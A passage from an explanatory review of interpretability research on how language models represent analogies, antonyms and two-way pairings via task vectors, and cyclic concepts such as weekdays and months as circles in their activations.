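| Derivation | 31.9% | 27.1% | 9.9% | 67.7% | 13.4% |
| Encyclopedic | 13.7% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Lexicographic | 6.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 9.7% | 9.0% |

ADA-002 did far better than word2vec on derivation but no better on encyclopedic relations. On lexicographic relations, the offset method scored less than one percentage point above the similarity baseline with ADA-002, and slightly below it with word2vec and Llama 2.

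The very low scores for the Llama models are weak evidence about which relations those models encode. Mahajan and colleagues fed in each word without context and took the activation after the last layer, which is used to predict the next token and represents the word's own meaning least.

### Arithmetic in a subspace

Feucht and colleagues suspected that an activation for "Athens" holds much more than the word's meaning, such as its spelling and capital letter, and that this extra information interferes with the vector arithmetic. To filter it out, they used attention heads, the components of a layer that copy information from one token to another. Earlier work had identified "concept" heads, which copy a word's meaning, and "token" heads, which copy its literal form.

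Each head has a matrix that determines what it copies. Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B to get one matrix, L. They multiplied every activation by L, then did the Athens − Greece + China arithmetic with the results.

On meaning-based analogies like this one, accuracy rose from 47% with the raw activations to 80% with the filter. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself did with five worked examples in its prompt. The filter seems to need only part of the space, because accuracy held up when L was cut from 4,096 dimensions to 256. However, the candidates were only the words in each task, which made the search easier than one over a whole vocabulary.

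The gains depended on the relation. Concept heads helped with capitals and with male and female family words, and token heads helped where the spelling changes, as in code → coding. Either kind worked for plural nouns, but verb forms such as search → searches needed token heads. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the selected heads had no advantage over the sum of all heads. Many-to-one tasks, such as finding a word's first letter, often failed, as did tasks that require detailed knowledge, such as matching national parks to states.

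Constant offsets also failed for opposites, and Feucht and colleagues attribute this to the algebra. But their explanation doesn't quite fit one of their two lists of opposites, in which every pair runs from the plain word to the prefixed one, as in likely → unlikely. Because no pair runs the other way, the pairs form separate chains, and a constant offset is possible. The proof therefore doesn't require the failure on that list, which comes from Llama 2 7B or from the filter.

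In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues asked people to rate completions of 846 analogy problems by humans and six language models. The closer an analogy came to a parallelogram in GloVe word vectors, the higher people rated it, with a regression coefficient of 0.193. When closeness was measured in the activations of four open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, the coefficient was only 0.033 to 0.094. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can produce good analogies with little sign of parallelograms in their activations. However, they used raw activations, in which Feucht and colleagues also found vector arithmetic unreliable, so a subspace of the activations may still contain clearer parallelograms.

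Liu and colleagues also used over 120,000 analogies to train a single transformation of GloVe's vectors to make parallelograms fit better. The top guess then matched 13.0% of the language models' answers, up from 6.3%, so the offsets were far from constant even after this training.

### How much of the failure is algebra?

Gladkova and colleagues' results for individual relations don't fit the idea that algebra explains the low scores. If it did, relations that can be constant offsets should score well and the others badly. On one set of vectors, capitals scored 77% and regular plurals 71%, as expected. But noun → noun + "less" (life → lifeless) scored 0% and verb → verb + "er" scored 2%, though the algebra allows both to be constant offsets. Antonyms such as up and down scored 33%, the best result in the lexicographic class. Opposites appear in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to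 be close together, and this test favours words with nearby vectors.

Some failures come from relying on a single example pair. Rogers and colleagues asked for the counterpart of "marry" using each of ten pairs such as acquire → reacquire. Only apply → reapply produced "remarry", and the others produced words such as "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying". *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) tests two remedies on word2vec-style vectors. One averages the offsets of many pairs. The other drops offsets and looks for a word that is similar to the query word and that a classifier assigns to the right group, for example "capitals".

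| Class | Single offset | Average offset | Similarity and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
| Derivation | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Lexicographic | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

The vectors evidently held much of the information about derivation, but in a form that an offset could not retrieve. In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) also found information that offsets missed. Across 19 sets of vectors, the average cosine between offsets was only 0.05 to 0.11, close to a right angle. Yet in every set, a flat boundary between first words and answers gave a direction that found the right answers more reliably than the average offset did.

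The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two sets of word vectors. In the standard test, word2vec scored 68.6% on inflection and Numberbatch scored 36.0%. But when Fournier and colleagues measured pairing consistency, Numberbatch scored higher, at 0.924 against 0.851 for word2vec.

Scores on analogy tests can be too low for two reasons. First, a question may have more good answers than the answer key lists. For example, if a trout goes with a river, a lion could go with a den, a savanna or a zoo. BATS accepts alternatives for many questions, but the lexicographic relations still did badly. Second, the test excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", this rules out the right answer, "white". Rogers and colleagues found this problem in the questions about colours, languages, and animals' young and shelters. The test therefore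 marks some questions about many-to-one relations wrong, whatever the vectors look like.

Word frequency matters too, and it is hard to separate from ambiguity. Gladkova and colleagues note that rare words lower accuracy, while common ones tend to have several uses ("dog" is also a verb), so a list of unambiguous animals would consist mostly of rare words. But frequency doesn't explain everything, since Liu and colleagues found that parallelograms still predicted people's ratings after accounting for the frequency of the answers.

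The lexicographic relations are the best candidates for a real algebraic limit, since they stayed low under every metric. Many of them have a structure that the proofs rule out, such as different animals sharing a category, or synonyms and antonyms working in both directions. But the classifier method also suits them badly, because synonyms don't form a group the way capitals do, and an average over ten relations hides the result for each one. If a list contained every pair of opposites in both directions, the offsets would cancel exactly, and their concentration would be −1/(N − 1) for N pairs, or −0.02 for 50 pairs, in any model. If the list gave each pair only once, the concentration could be anything up to 1, depending on which word came first.

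## How do language models produce opposites and other two-way pairings?

A constant offset cannot turn every word into its opposite, because adding it twice would have to return the original word, and only a zero offset does that. Yet adding one vector to a language model's activations can make it answer "big" with "small" and "small" with "big". Todd and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with function vectors, mainly in GPT-J.

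Todd and colleagues add the function vector at the last token of the prompt, which might be a colon or the word "means", and the later layers then produce the answer. An offset would instead be added to the activation for "big".

### Extracting a function vector

Adding the average activation from antonym prompts at layer 12 of GPT-J produced the right antonym in 24.3% of cases. But the average contains much besides the task, so Todd and colleagues looked for the components that carry the task itself. They searched among attention heads, because only these move information between tokens. GPT-J has 448 of them, and the search has five steps:

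1. Run the model on prompts with worked examples of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on prompts in which the answers are shuffled among the examples, so that no rule links the words to their answers.
3. In a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise.
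5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The ten attention heads kept for GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the worked examples. The same ten are used for every task, but their outputs differ from task to task.

Adding the antonym function vector gave the right answer in 48.2% of cases when the prompt had no examples. Todd and colleagues also tested the vector in ordinary sentences, using five openings such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". The antonym appeared within the next five tokens in 46% to 68% of cases with the vector and in under 3% without it. Even with the opening "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model gave an antonym 52.7% of the time. These scores cover only words whose opposites GPT-J can give after ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector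 brings out.

### Why the vector is not an offset

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a procedure that clearly differs from adding an offset. They wrote examples in the form "happy → sad", followed by an unrelated query word and a final arrow, and took the activation at that arrow. They then substituted it for the activation at the arrow in a prompt without examples, such as "hot →". The query word was unrelated to keep "hot" out of the extracted vector.

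After the replacement, the activation at the arrow is the same for every query. The word "hot" is now represented only in the activations at its own token, so later layers have to retrieve it from there and find its opposite. Across 18 tasks, including antonyms, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor the vector, they kept only 10% to 20%.

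Todd and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the layers at which the function vector works. Each layer adds its update to the existing activation, so a vector added at any layer remains in the sum until the end. A vector that led directly to the answer should therefore work in late layers too. But the function vector works best in early and middle layers, and its effect falls to almost nothing about two-thirds of the way through the network. In contrast, the offsets that Merullo and colleagues found for capitals have strong effects in late layers and little or none in early ones.

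Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector triggers a nonlinear computation, meaning that the result is not just the sum of a contribution from the word and a contribution from the vector. The toy model of opposites was nonlinear in this way because a later layer multiplied the number for the word by a number that depended on the task.

The evidence from late layers is weaker than it first looked. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly, adjusting the numbers in each vector until the model gave the right answers. These vectors kept some of their effect in late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so the collapse partly reflects how earlier researchers extracted their vectors. Yang and colleagues also found that later layers change the vector in a largely linear way, by rotating and stretching it. However, the late-layer effect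 they measured is an average over seven datasets, four of which ask for one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative". On those four, raising the scores of the label words helps whatever the input is.

A vector that only adds a fixed bonus to each word's output score rarely works for opposites. If the model would otherwise repeat its input, turning "hot" into "cold" requires a larger bonus for "cold" than for "hot", and turning "cold" into "hot" requires the reverse. The same vector can therefore produce both answers only if, for at least one of the two words, the model already ranks the opposite above the word itself.

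Todd and colleagues' measurements of individual words also suggest that the antonym vector's effect depends on the input. If the vector gave each word a fixed bonus, it would favour the same words for every query. When the query was "static", the vector made "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" about 40 to 55 times as likely. For another query, the likelihoods of "perpetual", "definitive" and "everlasting" increased most.

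Todd and colleagues tested whether the function vector works simply by promoting a set of words that suit the task. They treated the vector as if it were a final activation and looked at which words scored highest. For capitals these were mostly capital cities, but for antonyms they were words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". With a new vector that matched the scores of the top 100 words, the model gave antonyms only 4.8% of the time. Matching the scores of all 50,000 or so words raised this to 39.6%, but that many scores nearly determine a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the new vector may have been close to a copy of the original.

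The proof against offsets also covers longer cycles. A constant offset that fits the rest of a cycle fails at the step between its last and first items. Todd and colleagues tested function vectors for "next item" and "previous item" on lists that included weekdays, months, letters and numbers. Without a vector, GPT-J often repeated the query. With the "next item" vector, it went from Sunday to Monday, from December to January and from z to a. With the "previous item" vector, it went from Monday to Sunday and from January to December.

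For facts that run in one direction, a task vector can behave much more like an offset. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) plotted countries and capitals at layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium and found that adding the task vector to a country's vector gave a result close to the capital's vector. The paper also proved that a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) learns to recall facts by this kind of addition when it trains on questions and answers. It limits the claim to certain facts with one-token answers.

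If a vector only triggers a computation, it should identify the task but need not contain the solution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives an example from small transformers that learned to continue sequences from a set of random processes. In these models, the task vector represented how probable each process was, given the sequence so far. It did not directly encode how often one symbol followed another, which a model needs to predict the next symbol.

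Although opposites cannot form parallelograms, tasks that involve opposites sometimes can. Todd and colleagues combined function vectors for tasks on lists of words:

copy the last word + give the opposite of the first word − copy the first word

The result should make the model give the opposite of the last word. In Llama 2 70B it did so 47% of the time, slightly more often than a function vector made from examples of that task (43%) but less often than ordinary prompting (67%). In GPT-J it succeeded only 7% of the time.

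### A task vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that task vectors often fail on two-way pairings that the model can learn from examples. This suggests that a vector cannot trigger every procedure the model knows. They explain the failures with the linear combination conjecture, which holds that a task vector acts as a single worked example, blended from the examples in the original prompt.

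The conjecture comes from a simplified transformer with linear attention. It trains on prompts that contain inputs x and answers y = Wx, and has to infer the matrix W from them. When each example also has an arrow between x and y, the first layer can learn to store two sums at the arrow, a weighted sum of the inputs, x̄, and a sum of the answers with the same weights, ȳ. If we insert these sums into a prompt without examples, the model has to infer W from the single blended example x̄ → ȳ.

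With separate examples, the best one-layer model of this kind answers a new input x with a sum, which, apart from its overall scale, is

y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + …

The matrix weights each answer by the dot product of its input and x. With one blended example, the output is ȳ(x̄ · x), which is always a multiple of ȳ. The matrix therefore has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie on one line.

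For example, suppose "a" is (1, 0) and "A" is (0, 1), and the model is given the examples a → A and A → a. If the examples stay separate, the input (1, 0) gives (0, 1) and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 0). Blending them with equal weights gives x̄ = (1, 1) and ȳ = (1, 1). Both inputs now give (1, 1), which is equal parts "a" and "A", so the output identifies the letter but not its case.

Dong and colleagues proved more generally that, for non-zero vectors x and y, a rank-one matrix W with Wx = y and Wy = x exists only if y = x or y = −x. Because W has rank one, its outputs x and y lie on the same line through the origin, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is either 1 or −1.

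### Testing pairings in both directions

To test this on real models, Dong and colleagues built what they call bijection tasks. Each task combines a mapping that gives every item its own partner, such as lower case to upper case, with the reverse mapping. A prompt might contain a → A, B → b and c → C, followed by D, for which the right answer is d. Every input has one correct answer, but the model has to infer from the input which mapping to apply.

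They extracted vectors from prompts with ten examples and, like Hendel and colleagues, used them to replace the activation at the arrow. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-7B, Meta's model from early 2023.

| Pairing | Vector, left to right | Vector, right to left | Vector, both ways | Prompting, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
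| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| "Go" and "going" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| "Go" and "went" | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Go" and "gone" | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The result is clearest for letters. Llama-7B makes no mistakes with ten examples in the prompt, and a task vector handles each direction well on its own. When the directions are mixed, the vector still leads to the right letter, but whether that letter is uppercase or lowercase is close to random, as in the example above.

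The other pairings are harder to interpret because prompting also does worse on them. With English and French, prompting scores above 0.8 in each direction separately but only 0.54 on the mixture, so the vector doesn't explain the whole drop. The model would score about 0.5 if it only confused the two directions, but several of the vector's scores are well below that, so the model must be making other mistakes too.

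### Two different limits

The rank-one limit and the limit on constant offsets apply to different operations, though both seem to forbid two-way pairings. An offset adds the same vector to every input, while a rank-one matrix maps every input onto the same line.

| Relation | Constant offset | Rank-one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Many countries, each with its own capital | Possible | Impossible if the capitals do not share a line |
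| Several cities, all in France | Impossible | Possible |
| A pair with y = −x | Impossible | Possible |
| Any other pair of different items that swap | Impossible | Impossible |

The limit on offsets holds for any model, but the rank-one limit applies to a real language model only if it uses the task vector the way the simplified transformer does.

Llama-7B cannot be doing exactly that. If every output is a multiple of ȳ, the highest-scoring word depends only on whether the multiple is positive or negative, so there are at most two possible answers. Yet a task vector gets Llama-7B to give the correct upper-case form of 91% of lower-case letters. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that simplified transformers may miss much of what real models do. Their theory predicted a weakness that Llama-7B has, but the limit in the proof is too strict to describe the model.

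### Would more vectors help?

If one task vector acts as one example, several vectors should act as several examples. Each example contributes a rank-one matrix, and the sum of several such matrices can have a higher rank. In the small case with "a" and "A", two examples were enough to swap them.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-13B with prompts that contained one to four visible examples. A prompt with four examples has five arrows, counting the one after the query. The standard method replaces the activation only at the last arrow, while theirs replaces it at every arrow, each time with a vector from a different set of ten examples. On bijection tasks, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points (from 70.4% to 72.5% with four visible examples). On Pythia-12B, the gains were under one point.

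These gains are small. Adding examples to the prompt helped much more. With a single vector, Llama-13B scored 50.7% when the prompt had no examples and 70.4% when it had four. Dong and colleagues attribute the small effect of extra vectors to the model relying most on the last arrow. Each token can draw only on the text before it, so only the last arrow has access to the whole prompt.

### Why are antonyms an exception?

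Antonym pairs also work in both directions, yet the task vector scored 0.73 on them, not far below prompting. Dong and colleagues explain this score with the case y = −x, where the vector for a word's opposite is the exact negative of the word's own vector. This cannot be true of all antonyms, because a single rank-one matrix can negate only vectors on one line, so hot, cold, wet and dry would all have to lie on that line.

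The whole activations of antonyms do not look like exact negatives of each other, which would have a cosine similarity of −1. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) measured the cosine similarity of synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words in three models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. Past the first layer, nearly all the words were so similar that the measure did not distinguish the relations.

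This evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of the explanation, in which a model could reverse only the part of an activation that distinguishes a word from its opposite and leave what the two words share unchanged. For example, if hot is at (10, 1) and cold is at (10, −1), the second number flips sign, but the cosine between the two vectors is 0.98.

Some attention heads seem to contain a rule for opposites. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads whose matrices turn "hot" into "cold", "true" into "false" and "north" into "south", in models of various sizes and designs. Multiplying by a matrix can reverse a direction, which adding a vector cannot do. Yang and colleagues found that task vectors take effect mainly through the matrices that later heads use to transform what they copy. An antonym vector may therefore work through such heads, though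 this is a guess that combines separate findings.

### Telling antonyms from synonyms

Synonymy, like antonymy, is a two-way relation, so the algebra rules out a constant offset for both. But the two relations look quite different inside models. Diera and Scherp put pairs of words into sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad" and averaged the activations over all the tokens. They then trained linear probes to sort the pairs into five groups, including synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words.

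In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was correct on 98% of antonym pairs at the best layer and 74% of synonym pairs. Probes also did better on antonyms in the two smaller models, with best scores of 68% and 73%, compared with 49% and 54% for synonyms. Spelling may have helped the probes, because the pairs came from WordNet, where many antonyms differ only by a prefix. These results support only the claim that probes can read the relation between two words from the model's activations.

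Diera and Scherp next looked for the parts of the activation that the probes relied on. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a collection of 32,768. For each relation, they chose the 256 features with the most weight in the probe for Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the antonym features, the probe no longer identified 62% of the antonym pairs. Removing the synonym features did the same for only 24% of the synonym pairs. Inserting antonym features into unrelated pairs raised the share for which the probe favoured "antonym" by 79 percentage points.

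Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, so the choice of features matters. But Diera and Scherp chose features for their weight in a probe and then measured the result with a probe, which makes large effects unsurprising. They do not claim that the features change what the model writes.

According to a review of their paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers appear to have changed a Claude Haiku model's output by replacing the operation "antonym" with "synonym", or the word "small" with "hot", while leaving the rest in place. If so, the word and the operation would be separate parts of the activation, as in the toy model of opposites.

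### How far do the two accounts agree?

The 2023 and 2025 results are consistent for antonyms, with most of the computation happening in the later layers in both. The results for swapping a letter's case can also be reconciled if a vector triggers only a procedure that is the same for every input. "Give the opposite" is such a procedure, because the instruction is the same for "hot" and "cold". To swap a letter's case, the model must check the input and then choose between two procedures. With a full prompt, it can use the examples that resemble the query, such as the lower-case examples for a lower-case query. A single vector at the arrow may not preserve the distinction between lower-case and upper-case examples.

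The cycles are harder to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' theory. A rank-one matrix cannot take each weekday to the next, because all seven days would have to lie on one line, each a fixed multiple c of the day before. Seven steps must return to the starting day, so c⁷ = 1, which means c = 1 and all the days coincide. Yet Todd and colleagues' function vector takes GPT-J from Sunday to Monday and from Monday to Tuesday.

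The difference may come from the methods. Todd and colleagues add the outputs of ten selected heads to an existing activation, whereas Dong and colleagues overwrite the whole activation. The two groups also used different models. Extracting function vectors for the bijection tasks would help to settle this. If those vectors could swap upper and lower case, the failure would come from how Dong and colleagues make and insert vectors, not from task vectors in general.

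## How do language models represent weekdays, months and other cycles?

No constant offset can take every weekday to the next, but language models still answer questions about weekdays. In several models, the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, so the offset from each day to the next points in a different direction.

### A week on a circle

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around the unit circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Each day is then 360/7 ≈ 51.4° past the one before. Tuesday is at (0.623, 0.782), Wednesday at (−0.223, 0.975), Thursday at (−0.901, 0.434) and Friday at (−0.901, −0.434).

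"One day later" is a rotation by 51.4°, which takes any point (x, y) to

(0.623x − 0.782y, 0.782x + 0.623y)

The same rule maps each day's coordinates to the next day's, including Sunday's to Monday's.

However, the arrows between consecutive days point in different directions. The arrow from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782), and the arrow from Tuesday to Wednesday is (−0.846, 0.193). Both are 0.868 long, but their directions differ by 51.4°. The arrow from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.868), almost the reverse of the Monday-to-Tuesday arrow. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday arrow to Thursday gives (−1.278, 1.216), which is closer to Wednesday than to Friday.

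### Features that need more than one dimension

Two coordinates can make a pattern in a plane without belonging together. Latitude and longitude make a map, for instance, but a model could store them as two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a definition that sets such cases apart from features that really need several dimensions. They treat a feature as a function that gives each relevant input a point with one or more coordinates. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, in either of these ways:

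- The groups are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be like this.
- The points form two separate sets, and b is always zero in one of them. This happens with features that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into separate parts. An evenly filled circle is irreducible because its coordinates are not independent (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and no straight line contains more than two of its points. If the weekdays are only seven isolated points on a circle, a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, so on a strict reading the feature is reducible. Whether the weekdays count as irreducible therefore depends on whether any points lie between the days.

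Because real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, in bits, that the two coordinates share across all rotations. Despite the name, a high value means the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in one narrow strip. Irreducible features have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

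### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

To look for such features without deciding in advance what they are about, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, as Diera and Scherp did for antonyms. The encoder of such a network computes a strength for every feature in a large collection and sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its strength and adds up the results. For an activation x, training aims to minimize

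(distance between x and the sum)² + λ × (number of features with non-zero strength)

where the number λ sets the penalty for using many features at once.

This penalty affects how the network handles a circle. Two vectors are enough to span the plane of the circle, but then nearly every point would need both. The network can lower the penalty by learning many vectors that point to different parts of the circle and using only the nearest ones. Neighbouring vectors then point in similar directions, which suggests a way to find them:

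1. Group the features whose vectors have a high cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild the model's activations using only the features in one group.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along the directions in which they vary most, and look for shapes such as circles, by eye or with the two scores.

Using this procedure, Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. The weekday group had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, meaning that nearly half of its points fitted into one narrow strip. That is far from a perfect circle, but the group still ranked 9th of 1,000 when they combined the two scores. Months ranked 28th and years 15th.

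Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, also represented weekdays and months as circles. The word "winter" fell between December and January on the month circle. In GPT-2 the shape was closer to a cone, because a third direction corresponded to how strongly the feature was present, and the circle was wider where the feature was stronger.

### Do the models compute with these circles?

Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many each model answered correctly.

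| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 cannot do the task even though its activations contain the circles. Finding a circle therefore doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affects the answer. They trained a probe to find each starting day's position on the circle, then moved the activation to another day's position. They set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts, to remove any other information about the original day. If the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the new position is Thursday's, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

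In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score ended up 2.58 above the old answer's on average, which makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the old one. The plane from the sparse autoencoder, which was not fitted to this task, gave a lead of 2.01. When Engels and colleagues tried other points in the plane, the angle determined which day Mistral used as the starting day.

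Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition for these calculations, rather than rotating the starting day by the right number of steps. To work out six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then turns 14 into February.

The evidence comes from moving parts of activations between prompts. The model combines the starting month and the number of months at the last token, in layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the sum in "6 + 8 =" (14) and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they put the result of a months question into an addition prompt, the model gave the plain sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month. Some of the model's mistakes happened after the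 addition. On questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had usually reached the right sum (here 30) but failed to convert it to a month.

The model does use circles in the addition, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 7 or 12. A circle for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

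These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting day at its own token and in early layers. The weekday circle represents which day the prompt mentions, and later layers use it. Engels and colleagues' experiments did not establish how those layers calculate with it.

### Steering along the curve

If the days lie on a circle, a straight line between two of them passes through the inside, where there are no days. In the example above, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.217), close to the centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the straight path with one that follows the curve.

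They fitted the curve at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. First they reduced the activations to the 64 directions with the most variation. Then they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, such as "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday", and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

They also mapped the model's output. For each question, they recorded the probability of each weekday, plus one number for all other words together. They measured the distance between two such lists, p and q, by taking square roots first:

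distance = |√p − √q| / √2

This is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two lists have no possible answer in common. The outputs also form a loop, because a model that gives Friday the highest probability gives most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Distances along the activation loop correlated with distances along the output loop at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated with distances along the output loop at only 0.89 and 0.53.

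When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from one day to another, the most likely answer passed through the days in between. Moving the activation in a straight line instead made the answer jump from one day to a distant one. Goodfire, the company behind the research, shows this in an interactive example in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, where the straight route also produces words that are not days.

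The table shows how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal outputs, added up over the whole route. Lower numbers are better.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Letters and ages have a beginning and an end, and their curves don't close. The advantage therefore comes from following the bend, even when the concept isn't a cycle. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by searching for activations that produce a smooth sequence of outputs. The resulting paths were much closer to the fitted curve than straight lines were.

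But both routes end at the same point. Adding the vector from Monday's average to Thursday's takes Monday to Thursday. It goes wrong only if we add part of the vector or add it to a different day. The comparison concerns intermediate settings, so it doesn't show that straight steering misses its target.

In August 2026, a replication on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, found the same loops in the activations and in the outputs, with every day in order. The spacing in the activations was uneven. The shortest gap between neighbouring days was about 5% of the loop and the longest about 25%, while equal spacing would make each gap 14%. "One day later" is therefore only roughly a rotation by a fixed angle. The replication did not test steering.

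### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve through the seven weekdays also passes through points between them, and those points may have a meaning too. Chris Olah suggested in the 2024 update from Anthropic that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for a continuous representation. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

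Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that the shifts represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as clock times did.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway to that of a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along a separate direction, from "early" to "late", changed it by one to two hours. So the model has a direction for time of day that lies almost entirely outside the plane of the ring.

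The gaps don't seem to represent uncertainty either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved along that line towards the centre rather than across to the other day.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the steering along the curve at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, it changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the smooth change to how few layers remain after layer 28 to amplify or suppress small differences.

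Part of the staircase comes from the output scores of the weekday names, although a weaker staircase remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names. This criticism also applies easily to weekdays because there are only seven of them. Colours, which vary continuously, could give a different result. For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven separate points in a circular order.

### Does a circle refute linearity?

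These findings contradict the idea that every concept has its own single direction. But a circle lies in a plane, which two directions span, and a rotation is a linear map, because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Engels and colleagues accept this, and use "not one-dimensionally linear" to mean only that the features need a flat space with more than one dimension.

Linear probes also work on circular representations. In the evenly spaced week, a probe with weights (0.623, 0.782) gives Tuesday a score of 1, Monday and Wednesday 0.623, and every other day a negative score, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. Olah notes more generally that each position on such a circle has its own ray from the centre, and that a probe or steering vector for one fixed property needs only that ray. The cone in GPT-2 also fits his account of linearity, in which a stronger concept has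 a longer vector.

Gupta and colleagues' work on ordinary text supports the idea that concepts combine by addition. They took tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and swapped in the other six days. The activations for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, mostly because the preceding words moved all seven days together. Subtracting this shared movement reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius. A change of context is therefore much closer to a constant offset than a change of day is.

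A matrix that takes each day to the next is weak evidence by itself, because activations have thousands of dimensions and the matrix has to fit only seven points. Unless those points lie in a flat space of fewer than six dimensions, some affine map will take each one to the next, even if they are arranged at random. The circle is informative because a simple rotation in two dimensions takes each day close to the next.

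A rotation is also linear only if its angle is fixed. In "k days after Monday", the angle depends on the prompt, and adding angles a and b requires products:

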